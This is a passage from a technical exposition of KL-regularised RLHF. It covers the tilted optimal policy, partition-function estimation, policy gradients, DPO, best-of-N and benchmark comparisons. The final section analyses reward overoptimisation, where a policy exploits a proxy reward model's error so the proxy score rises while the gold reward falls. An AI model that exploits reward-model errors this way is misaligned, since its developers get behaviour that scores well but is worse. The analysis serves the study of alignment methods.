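Σ_i w_i log(n·w_i).

No weight can exceed 1, so the estimated divergence cannot exceed log n, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 9.2 for 10,000. In the safety experiment, which used 10,000 responses per prompt, the curve of reward against divergence ended at 9.14 nats, probably because of this sample-size limit rather than a limit of the model. Near the limit, almost all the weight falls on the highest-scoring response in the sample. The estimated optimum can never score higher than that response, even if the true optimum does.

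### Sampling without the partition function

We can sample from the tilted policy without knowing Z. To do this, we draw responses from the reference policy and accept each with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward.

The average number of draws per accepted response is exp(r_max/β)/Z, which is also the largest value of π_tilted(y)/π_ref(y) for the prompt. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) calls the largest such ratio over all prompts and responses the coverage coefficient. It is high when the reference policy rarely produces responses that the tilted policy favours. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, it is 2.67, so an accepted response takes fewer than three draws on average. In the example with one correct answer in 10,000, it is about 6,900. If rewards lie between 0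 and R, the coefficient cannot exceed exp(R/β).

Foster and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can avoid this much computation by searching for good responses more cleverly.

In this setting, each response y has a vector φ(y) of d numerical features. Each policy in the family has a vector θ of d parameters and gives y a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β), where ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ is a weighted sum of the response's features. The setting assumes that the tilted policy belongs to this family, for some unknown vector θ*. The algorithm is given the sets of possible responses and parameters, but not the reference policy's probabilities or the features. In one sampling query, it submits a θ and receives one response drawn from that policy, along with the response's features. It can also query the reward of any response.

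This access is generous. The algorithm can sample from any policy in the family with a single query, however hard that policy's partition function would be to compute. Even so, suppose that rewards differ by at most 1 and that d is at least 1/β³. Any algorithm that reliably comes close to the best value of the penalised objective must either ask for the rewards of at least an eighth of all responses or make a number of sampling queries of order

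min{ exp(1/(2β)), C },

where C is the largest coverage coefficient that the algorithm has to handle. For smaller d, the minimum includes a third term, exp(β²d/2).

The proof uses a case with a single good response that the reference policy rarely produces. Other policies in the family are also unlikely to produce it unless θ points in almost the same direction as θ*. To find it, the algorithm can try different directions, which may take a number of tries exponential in d, or draw roughly C responses from the reference policy. Unlimited access to r* doesn't help much, because the algorithm has to find the response before it can query its reward, and there are too many responses to query them all.

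A fast method that worked for every reference policy and reward would solve these hidden-response problems with fewer queries than they require, so no such method exists within this access model. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and many real tasks may be much easier. The access model also excludes the exact probabilities of responses, which a developer with access to the network can compute. The bound is also weak for moderate β. The exponential term is only 148 at β = 0.1, but it is about 7 × 10¹⁰ at β = 0.02.

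Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm for the same setting. The number of responses it samples grows polynomially with the coverage coefficient, but the number of rewards it needs does not depend on the coefficient. Poor coverage can therefore make the tilted policy hard to compute even when learning the reward takes little data.

Extra structure can greatly reduce the computation needed. Suppose the tilted policy doubles the probability of the right token at each of 100 steps. The coverage coefficient for whole responses is then 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, but the largest ratio for any single token is 2. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm can succeed with computation polynomial in the token-level ratio if it can restart from any partial response and the tilted policy has a sufficiently simple token-by-token form.

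### Representing the tilted policy in a network

A language model must produce its responses one token at a time. Let V(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions of a partial response s. The tilted policy chooses the next token a with probability

π_tilted(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × V(s, a) / V(s).

Z is the value of V before the first token. To reproduce the tilted policy exactly, a network has to account for every possible completion at each token.

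Suppose the prompt is a very large number, and the reward is 1 if the response gives its prime factors and 0 otherwise. A computer can compute this reward quickly by multiplying the factors and testing whether they are prime. The reference policy gives the correct factors some tiny probability, so for small enough β the tilted policy almost always gives them. A network that matched the tilted policy on every such prompt would have to work out the first digit of a factor before writing anything, and nobody knows an efficient way to factorise large numbers on an ordinary computer. The tilted policy is therefore well defined, but there may be no network of practical size that represents it.

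The policy may also be unattainable because the model cannot represent it. Dymetman's toy network, for instance, was too simple to represent its ideal distribution. Foster and colleagues show that even if the reward is a weighted sum of the features that a simple token-by-token model uses, the tilted policy may not belong to that model's family.

### Rewards with a tractable partition function

For rewards of 0 and 1, the formula for Z contains only one unknown, the reference policy's success rate. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, use this in a method called A\*-PO. They draw eight answers to each mathematics problem from the reference policy, estimate β log Z, and train the policy to satisfy

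β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

Their guarantee assumes that the reference policy's success rate on every problem is at least some v > 0. The error from estimating Z grows with min{exp(1/β) − 1, 1/v}, so it can be large if successes are rare. They consider the assumption realistic because they don't expect reinforcement learning to solve problems that the reference policy almost never solves. If the success rate is 0.05, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one correct answer.

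In an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, using more than eight answers per problem did not noticeably improve accuracy. Discarding problems with no correct answer among the eight cut training time by 28% and slightly raised accuracy. But this step would almost always discard a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts, so the method does not solve the case in which estimation fails.

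Brantley and colleagues also use β = 0.5 to estimate β log Z but β = 0.001 in training. If one answer in eight is correct, the estimate is 0.29 at β = 0.5 and 0.998 at β = 0.001, nearly the same as if all eight were correct. The larger β gives a smoother estimate, but with two different values, generally no policy satisfies the training equation exactly, and their guarantee is for a single β.

Kim and colleagues instead train a second network to predict Z for each problem while the policy is learning. They measure the KL penalty from the current policy rather than the original reference policy, and show that the learned value of β log Z is then close to the current policy's accuracy. The approximation works because the policy changes little at each step, but it does not hold for the exact optimum when β is small. For example, with 50% accuracy and β = 0.1, the true value of β log Z is 0.93.

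Matrenok and colleagues make Z tractable by changing the reward. They replace each response's score with its quantile, the share of reference responses that score no higher. If the original scores vary continuously, the quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

This sum is about 2,203 at β = 0.1 and can be calculated without sampling. Estimating the quantile of each training response still requires sampling, but the error is modest: with ten reference responses, the estimate for a response at the 90th percentile has a standard error of about 0.09. The experiments used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. In one of them, the method raised a model's average pass rate on LeetCode programming tests from 20.9% to 32.7%.

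The new reward also has a different optimum. With quantile rewards and β = 0.1, the tilted policy multiplies no response's probability by more than about 10, and its divergence is only 1.3 nats. Matrenok and colleagues describe it as approximately the best of 1/β + 1 samples, here 11. The quantiles preserve the ranking of responses but discard how much better one is than another, so a small stylistic improvement counts as much as the correction of a dangerous medical error if both move a response up by the same number of places.

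When only a few scores are possible, the quantiles are not evenly spread and the formula for Z fails. In that case, Matrenok and colleagues estimate how often each score occurs. In the three-response example, the quantiles of A, B and C are 0.72, 1 and 0.02, and the new optimum at β = 0.5 gives B 41% of the probability instead of 75%. In the example with one correct answer in 10,000, wrong answers have a quantile of 0.9999 and correct ones 1. At β = 0.1, the quantile reward raises the odds of a correct answer by only 0.1%, whereas the original reward multiplies them by 22,026.

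Developers can transform the quantiles again to restore larger differences between rewards. For example, if they give the rewards a standard normal distribution, Z is exactly exp(1/(2β²)) and does not need to be estimated. At β = 0.1, Z is e⁵⁰. But the tilted policy is then 50 nats from the reference policy, so finding its typical responses by sampling from the reference policy would take about e⁵⁰ attempts.

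## Algorithms that stand in for the exact optimum

Practical algorithms approximate the tilted policy without computing Z exactly. Most of them rely on Z being the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when responses are compared. Policy-gradient methods compare responses just sampled from the current policy. Direct preference optimisation compares the two responses in a labelled pair, and best-of-N compares a batch of responses generated when a user asks for one. All of these methods can fall short of the optimum even when the reward is perfect.

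### Policy gradients

A policy-gradient method changes the network's parameters θ in the direction that raises the objective J fastest. For one prompt, that direction is

∇J = E_{y∼π_θ}[ ( r(y) − β log( π_θ(y) / π_ref(y) ) ) ∇ log π_θ(y) ],

where ∇ log π_θ(y) is the change in parameters that makes y more likely. The algorithm draws responses from the current policy, subtracts the KL penalty from each reward, and makes each response more likely in proportion to the result.

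Z does not appear in the gradient of J because subtracting a constant from all the scores leaves the average update unchanged. This holds because probabilities add up to one, which makes the average of ∇ log π_θ(y) over the policy's own responses zero. Since J equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π_tilted) and β log Z is one of these constants, following the gradient reduces the reverse divergence from the tilted policy.

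In the three-response example, A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 and rewards of 0, 1 and −1. Training starts at the reference policy, where the penalty is zero and the mean reward is 0.26. If each response has its own parameter, the gradient for each is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the mean, which gives −0.182 for A, +0.207 for B and −0.025 for C. At the tilted policy for β = 0.5, all three responses have the same penalised score, β log Z ≈ 0.51, so the gradient is zero.

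A real network can't set each probability separately, and gradient ascent may stop short of the best policy the network can represent, as it did in Dymetman's toy model.

Sampling noise adds a second error, because each update uses only a few responses. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, reduces this noise by training a second network, the critic, to predict the expected score, which PPO subtracts from the actual score. PPO also reuses each batch of responses for several updates. To limit the harm from outdated samples, it removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, of its value when the batch was generated.

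GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no critic. It draws several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean leaves the direction of the average update unchanged, but the division changes the target. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, the policy answers a prompt correctly 90% of the time, and the KL penalty is a separate term. The standard deviation is 0.3, and dividing by it has the same effect as multiplying β by 0.3. At 50% accuracy the factor is 0.5. The same β therefore sets different targets for prompts with different accuracy, and these targets move as the policy improves.

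If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. All eight rewards are then equal, so the reward term contributes nothing to the update.

### Estimating the KL penalty during training

Training has to estimate the KL penalty too. The usual estimate is the log-ratio log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) of a sampled response, which is correct on average but noisy. In the earlier example, where fine-tuning moves two responses from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the true divergence is 0.37 nats. A single sample gives either 0.59 or −1.61, with a standard deviation of 0.66.

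*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) removes part of this noise. The divergence between two models is a sum over all partial responses, where each term is the partial response's probability times the divergence between the models' next-token distributions after it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is small enough to compute each next-token divergence exactly. The method samples a response, computes this divergence at every position, and adds up the results. The only remaining noise comes from which partial responses the policy generates. In the two-response example, no noise remains if each response is a single token. The same approach gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

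A KL estimate with the right average value can still have the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares two places to put the log-ratio. Subtracting it from the reward, as in the formula for ∇J, gives the correct gradient on average. Adding it to the loss and differentiating it directly gives an expected gradient of E[∇ log π_θ(y)], which is zero. With β = 0.5, this second method in effect trains with β = 0 plus some noise, even though the logged KL values are accurate.

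The original version of GRPO uses a different estimate in the loss, q − 1 − log q, where q is π_ref/π_θ for the sampled token. This estimate is never negative, and its average is again the reverse divergence. But differentiating it gives −E[q ∇ log π_θ], which is the gradient of the forward divergence at that token. If A, B and C are single tokens, maximising reward minus 0.5 times the forward divergence gives them probabilities of 29.2%, 70.4% and 0.45%, compared with 25.3%, 74.6% and 0.1% under the tilted policy. This makes the bad response C nearly five times as likely as it should be.

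Developers often clip the log-ratio as well, so that a few extreme samples don't destabilise training. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse the effect of clipping it to between −τ and τ. With rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on sampling error is proportional to 1 + 2βτ, so a smaller τ makes it tighter. The bound also shrinks with more prompts and more responses per prompt, although extra responses can't make up for too few prompts. Clipping changes the objective too, which introduces an error that more data can't remove.

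The change can be large. In the earlier example with one correct answer in 10,000 attempts and β = 0.1, the tilted policy is right 69% of the time. With τ = 5, the penalty on a response cannot exceed 0.5, and every policy that is right at least 99.3% of the time maximises the clipped objective. With a gold reward, the extra accuracy may be welcome, but β no longer controls how far the policy drifts.

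### When an accurate reward teaches slowly

A perfect reward can also make policy-gradient training very slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the variance of the reward over responses from the current policy. When the policy's likely responses all score about the same, the variance is low and each response's reward is close to the mean, so the updates are tiny.

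Razin and colleagues prove in their main theorem that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. Low variance was already known to produce a small gradient, but a small gradient could in principle grow quickly. They rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. The result assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

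Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, which is how often they rank pairs of responses correctly. Accuracy does not measure how much the scores vary. A reward can rank every response perfectly but give nearly equal scores to all the likely ones, and training on it can then be arbitrarily slow. Training can be fast with a reward that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if it gives one good response a much higher score than everything else. Razin and colleagues prove both claims for policies in which every response has its own parameter. The second reward works well only because the response it scores highest happens to be good.

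The experiments used a published reward model as the synthetic gold reward and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO, a policy-gradient method. All rewards were normalised to the same scale. Five proxies ranked between 59% and 66% of the policy's own responses correctly and had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The gold reward had a variance of 0.256. Another reward preserved the gold ranking but shrank the gaps between scores, which reduced the variance to 0.111.

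The squeezed reward raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate rewards. In the first couple of epochs, one proxy raised the gold score faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward's variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and a broader measure of accuracy. These correlations cover only a handful of reward models, and the proxies' advantage was temporary. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under a proxy and could fall.

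When β is positive, shrinking the reward gaps also changes the tilted policy, so the possible gain is smaller and slower to reach. But the theorem also covers β = 0, where rewards with the same ranking have the same best response, so slow optimisation is a problem even when the optimum doesn't change.

Reward variance depends on the policy too. A reward that is high only for a response one model often writes will barely vary across the responses of a model that never writes it. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models. Best-of-N does not have this problem, since a perfectly accurate ranking is always enough to pick the best response in a batch.

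### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on labelled comparisons without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. It starts from the tilted-policy formula solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of the preferred response y_w and the other response y_l. Substituting gives

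r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) + β log Z(x) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − β log Z(x).

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two β log Z(x) terms cancel. Let r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. The loss for one comparison is the ordinary reward-model loss with r̂ in place of a learned score:

−log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)))) ].

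Computing it requires four probabilities, one for each of two responses under each of two models, and a network can provide them directly. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the tilted policy gives B an implicit reward of 0.49 and A one of −0.51. This gap of 1 equals the gap in r, so the formula gives the correct probability, 73%, that labellers will choose B over A.

The gradient of the loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. It weights each pair by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 points higher than the other's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

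Writing the reward in this form does not restrict which preferences DPO can fit. For any reward, we can add a constant to all the scores for a prompt so that Z(x) becomes 1, and the shifted reward has the form of r̂ for some policy.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, give conditions under which DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same solutions:

- The reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy network can through its log-probabilities.
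- The policy network can represent the best solutions.
- Both methods optimise their objectives exactly.

They also assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The equivalence then holds for any number of comparisons, but it only means that the two methods share the same set of solutions. With limited data, that set can include very bad policies.

Suppose labellers compare A with B many times but never see C. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, and is lowest when that ratio is 2.96. The tilted policy has this ratio, but so does a policy that gives A about 2.5%, B about 7.5% and the bad response C 90%. The second policy is 3.2 nats from the reference policy, compared with 0.47 for the tilted one, but DPO doesn't measure this distance because it never samples from the policy. Two-stage training has the same ambiguity in principle, because the data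 don't determine C's reward either. In practice, the reward model may generalise well enough to give C a modest score, and the KL penalty on the policy's own samples then keeps C rare.

A second failure arises because most datasets have only one label per pair. As with noiseless labels, the loss then keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward grows. If B beat A in that one comparison, the exact minimum gives A no probability relative to B for any β, even if labellers would choose A 27% of the time. Developers have to rely on early stopping or the network's limited flexibility to prevent this.

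### Which divergence DPO minimises

*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO also approximates the tilted policy in the wrong direction. The paper extends DPO's loss from pairs to K responses drawn from the reference policy and scored by a reward model. As K grows, the gradient approaches that of the forward divergence KL(π_tilted‖π), whereas maximising the original objective minimises the reverse divergence KL(π‖π_tilted). Both divergences are zero at the tilted policy, so the choice matters only if the network can't represent that policy.

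Suppose the tilted policy writes "aa" half the time and "bb" half the time, but the network is too simple to make its second letter depend on its first. Minimising the forward divergence makes each letter a or b with equal probability, so the network writes "ab" or "ba" half the time, although the tilted policy never does. Minimising the reverse divergence makes the network write only "aa" or only "bb". Every response is good, but one of the two good responses is lost. Ji and colleagues prefer the second outcome, and it is clearly better for a user who wants one good answer.

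An alternative, EXO (efficient exact optimisation), also draws K responses from the reference policy. It turns the implicit rewards into probabilities over those K responses, does the same with the actual rewards, and minimises the reverse KL divergence between the two distributions. Normalising over K responses avoids summing over every possible response. The gradient matches that of the true objective only as K approaches infinity, and a small K will miss responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

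The methods were tested by training Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those that labellers had preferred. When both methods learned from pairs, EXO won 55% of comparisons and DPO 30.5%. With a reward model, EXO won 64%, PPO 52% and the extended version of DPO 41%, while the best of 128 samples won 60%. When the task was writing positive film reviews, the extended DPO improved on the pairwise version at K = 4 but got worse at K = 8, which fits the theory.

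The size of DPO's deficit probably depends on tuning. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also trained Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries with DPO, and the model won 54.9% of comparisons with human-written references. The opponents and judges differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. The argument about direction is also weakest for pairwise DPO, the most common version, because the proof needs many responses per prompt.

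### Why training on fresh samples helps

Many experiments have found that online methods, which train on the policy's own new responses, do better than offline ones. If two-stage training and DPO have the same solutions, training on new responses should bring no benefit, because a reward model contains no information that was not in the preference comparisons, and sampling from the policy adds none.

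To isolate the cause, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used the DPO loss for both the offline and online versions. The offline version trained on the original comparisons. For the online version, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked 25 new responses to each prompt, and the top and bottom responses became the training pair. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's summaries with human-written ones.

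| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the supervised model took the same number of gradient steps as offline DPO, so extra steps don't explain its lead. A second pass of offline training raised the smaller model only to 52.2%. Differences in reward variance don't explain the lead either, because the policy was trained only on which response was better. The online version, however, used far more computation to generate and score responses.

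Swamy and colleagues propose that two-stage training benefits from a "generation–verification gap", meaning that recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A simple reward model may be easy to learn from limited data, even if the policy that maximises it is complicated. The earlier example of factorising large numbers is an extreme case. Two-stage training considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline DPO searches all policies that fit the comparisons, including many that correspond to no simple standard. Swamy and colleagues present evidence that better regularisation, easier optimisation on fresh samples, and wider training data for the reward model do not fully account for the benefit. They describe their own explanation as the one with the least evidence against it.

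### Regression on the optimal policy's equation

Regression methods such as A\*-PO (Brantley et al.) fit the policy to the tilted-policy equation by least squares. These methods use a biased estimate of β log Z, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. When responses are sampled from the current policy, an error in this estimate adds noise to the gradient but does not change its average direction, because the average gradient of the squared error is −2β times the gradient of J whatever constant replaces β log Z. A\*-PO needs only one new response per prompt, and on competition mathematics problems it brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 76.2% accuracy in 11 hours. PPO and GRPO reached 74.4% and 73.2% in about 20 hours, and both moved further from the reference policy.

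### Best-of-N

Best-of-N leaves the network unchanged and works in three steps:

1. Draw N independent responses from the reference policy.
2. Score each one with the reward.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

Best-of-N never needs the responses' probabilities or Z. Its divergence from the reference policy has a simple formula,

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

which gives 1.20 nats for N = 8, 3.86 for N = 128 and 8.21 for N = 10,000.

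Best-of-N sampling picks the response with the highest reward, which is also the one with the highest reward quantile u under the reference policy. If no two responses tie and no single response has appreciable probability, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for responses drawn from that policy. The largest of N such values has density N·u^(N−1), so the KL divergence from the reference policy is the integral of N·u^(N−1) log(N·u^(N−1)) from 0 to 1, which equals log N − (N−1)/N.

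*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula, which early papers treated as exact for language models, is in general only an upper bound. In the three-response example, best-of-8 returns B 92.8% of the time and A 7.2%, so the true divergence is 0.95 nats instead of 1.20. As N grows, the true divergence approaches 1.27 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. Ties can also make the true divergence smaller than the formula's value. If a program marks answers right or wrong and half of the reference policy's answers are right, best-of-8 with random tie-breaking has a divergence of only 0.67 nats. The paper also proposes a tighter estimate that uses the reference probability of the returned response. When best-of-8 returns B, this estimate is 1.03 nats.

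Even with a gold reward, best-of-N does not sample from the tilted policy, because it ignores how much better one response is than another. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates this with three responses that have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 returns the middle response half the time, although it is only slightly better than the worst, and the best response 19% of the time. A tilted policy with the same divergence, 0.42 nats, returns the middle response 19% of the time and the best response 34% of the time. Best-of-4 achieves only about 66% of the gain in reward possible at that divergence.

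For normally distributed rewards, best-of-N does much better. The best of eight draws is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, which is 92% of the maximum gain of 1.55 for any policy with the same KL divergence (1.20 nats). With 10,000 draws, the average gain is 3.85 out of a possible 4.05, or 95%.

### Soft best-of-N and other samplers

Soft best-of-N changes only the last step. Instead of always returning the top response, it returns response i with probability

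exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β),

where the sum runs over the N responses drawn. As β approaches zero this becomes ordinary best-of-N, and for very large β it returns one of the N at random, which is the same as sampling from the reference policy.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the resulting distribution π_N approaches the tilted policy at a known rate:

KL(π_tilted‖π_N) ≤ log(1 + χ²/N),

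where χ² is the variance of π_tilted(y)/π_ref(y) under the reference policy. For large N the bound is about χ²/N, so doubling the number of samples roughly halves it. This is the O(1/N) convergence in the paper's title result, and a matching lower bound shows that no faster rate holds in general. The expected reward converges at the same rate.

The constant can be very large. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, χ² is 1.08, so eight samples bring the bound down to 0.13 nats. In the example with one correct answer in 10,000 at β = 0.1, χ² is about 4,730, and bringing the bound below 0.1 nats takes about 45,000 samples. Soft best-of-N cannot return an answer that is not among the N samples from the reference policy.

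Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, review a variant called best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of responses, N, from a Poisson distribution. When rewards are uniformly distributed, this comes close to the tilted policy, and it matches exactly if we redraw whenever N is zero. If the Poisson distribution has mean μ before that correction, the best response's quantile u has density proportional to exp(μu), which is the tilted policy for β = 1/μ. The quantile rewards of Matrenok and colleagues are designed to be uniform, and would be if there were no ties.

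Rejection sampling gives exact draws from the tilted policy only if the developer knows the highest possible reward. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, a developer who thinks the maximum is 0 will accept every A and every B, and get B 28% of the time instead of 75%.

Sequential Monte Carlo, the method behind Hwang and colleagues' agents, selects among responses before they are complete. Ideally, it would score each partial response s by V(s), the average of exp(r/β) over completions of s, but V(s) is as hard to compute as Z, so algorithms estimate it. With suitable weights, the effect of errors in the estimate vanishes as the number of parallel responses grows. With few responses, a poor estimate can lead the algorithm to discard every one that would have turned out well.

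### How close the methods come

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 reference responses per prompt to estimate the highest reward that any policy could achieve at each divergence, then compared four methods with that estimate. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts with Pythia-1B and giving safe answers to harmful requests with the chat model Zephyr-7B. The table shows each method's largest gain in reward within the range of divergence that the estimate covered, which was up to 7.96 nats for summaries and 9.14 nats for safety.

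| Method | Gain, safety | Share of limit | Gain, summaries | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

Best-of-N also stayed close to the limit at smaller divergences, while the three trained methods were well below it throughout. PPO's figure for summaries may be too high, because it comes from one of two runs that Monteiro Paes and colleagues considered too noisy to plot. The best of the remaining runs gained 0.187.

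The near-perfect scores for best-of-N in the table partly result from how the comparison was set up. When β is very small, the estimated limit puts almost all its weight on the best of 10,000 sampled responses, which is the kind of response best-of-10,000 returns. The agreement at moderate divergences is stronger evidence, because the estimate there draws on many responses. That agreement also fits the calculation for normally distributed rewards. The way divergence was measured is unlikely to have made best-of-N look better than it is, since the usual formula overstates its divergence and the team used the tighter estimate.

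Poor tuning might explain some of the gap for the trained methods. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried 13 to 18 settings for each method on each task. PPO was very sensitive to its settings, with gains from 0.92 to 2.08 on the safety task, so a wider search might have found something better. GRPO was less sensitive, with gains between 1.89 and 2.12 for all 13 of its settings on that task, which suggests that its shortfall has another cause. Repeating the safety runs with five random seeds changed the area under the curve of reward against divergence by about 10% or less, but the summary runs varied more.

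Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that the trained methods may do worse because they see fewer responses per prompt or because the rewards are badly calibrated, but they leave the question open. Best-of-N also uses the reward model every time it answers, whereas a trained network has to produce a good response without it. DPO is at a further disadvantage here because it was trained on the preference data, not on the reward that the benchmark measures.

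Best-of-N gets its advantage by generating and scoring many responses each time it is used, whereas a trained network writes only one. Getting close to the limit at the highest divergences took almost 10,000 responses per prompt. For a 50-token summary, the model would have to write about 500,000 tokens, and the reward model would have to score all of them. At 1.2 nats, eight samples are enough, so best-of-N is practical.

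Best-of-N, PPO and GRPO were all evaluated with the same trained reward models they optimised. This makes the benchmark a clean test of optimisation, but it shows only which method best raises a reward model's score, and a method that is better at this will also be better at exploiting the model's mistakes.

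## What is lost when a proxy replaces the gold reward

To isolate the effect of a reward model's mistakes, suppose a developer can compute the tilted policy exactly but has only a learned reward r̃ to tilt towards.

### One rare error

In the three-response example, A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 and gold rewards of 0, 1 and −1. Suppose the proxy scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 3. The table shows the policy tilted towards this proxy. For comparison, the last column gives the mean gold reward of the policy tilted towards r*.

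| β | Probability of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | Mean gold reward when optimising r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.020 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.216 | 1.06 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.745 | 2.42 | −0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The mean gold reward peaks at just under 0.30, near β = 2.2. As β decreases further, the policy is overoptimised, with the proxy reward still rising while the gold reward falls.

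The error hardly shows before optimisation. C makes up one response in fifty, and its inflated score raises the mean proxy reward by only 0.08. The proxy correctly ranks 91% of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy.

Tilting towards the proxy multiplies the odds of C relative to B by exp(2/β), because the proxy scores C 2 points higher. This factor is 2.7 at β = 2 and 55 at β = 0.5. B starts out 14 times as probable as C, so C overtakes it once β falls below 2/log 14, or 0.76. Making C rarer does little to stop this, because the threshold depends only on the logarithm of the starting ratio. If C were 100 times rarer, it would still overtake B once β fell below 0.28.

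As 1/β increases, the mean gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of r* and r̃ under the current policy, so more optimisation helps only while this covariance is positive. At the reference policy it is 0.13, because most pairs consist of A and B, which the proxy ranks correctly. As A becomes rarer, more of the pairs consist of B and C, which the proxy ranks incorrectly, and the covariance turns negative.

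Best-of-N does better in this example because it uses only the ranking of the scores, so how much C's score is inflated doesn't matter. With N = 6, its mean gold reward is 0.65 and its divergence is 0.76 nats. The tilted policy with the same divergence has a higher mean proxy reward but a mean gold reward of only 0.07. Best-of-N also fails eventually, because larger batches contain C more often, and its mean gold reward falls below zero at N = 35.

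### An exact formula for the loss

Tilting towards the proxy is the same as tilting towards the gold reward and then tilting again by the residual. Let π* be the policy tilted towards r*, and let ρ = r̃ − r* be the residual. The policy tilted towards the proxy is

π̃(y) = π*(y) · exp(ρ(y)/β) / E_π*[ exp(ρ/β) ].

Monteiro Paes and colleagues combine this with their covariance formula for the gain in reward. The loss, meaning the mean gold reward of π* minus that of π̃, is

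loss = Cov_ref( r*, [exp(r*/β) / Z*] · [1 − exp(ρ/β) / E_π*[exp(ρ/β)]] ),

where Z* is the partition function for r*. An equivalent form is easier to read:

loss = −Cov_π*( r*, exp(ρ/β) ) / E_π*[ exp(ρ/β) ].

The loss is positive when the responses that the proxy overrates most tend to be the worse ones.

In the example, the residual is 4 for C and 0 for A and B. At β = 0.5, exp(ρ/β) is therefore about 2,981 for C and 1 for A and B, and its average under π* is 3.91. The second tilt multiplies C's probability by 762, raising it from about 0.001 to 0.74, and divides the probabilities of A and B by 3.9. The mean gold reward drops from 0.75 to −0.55, a loss of 1.30.

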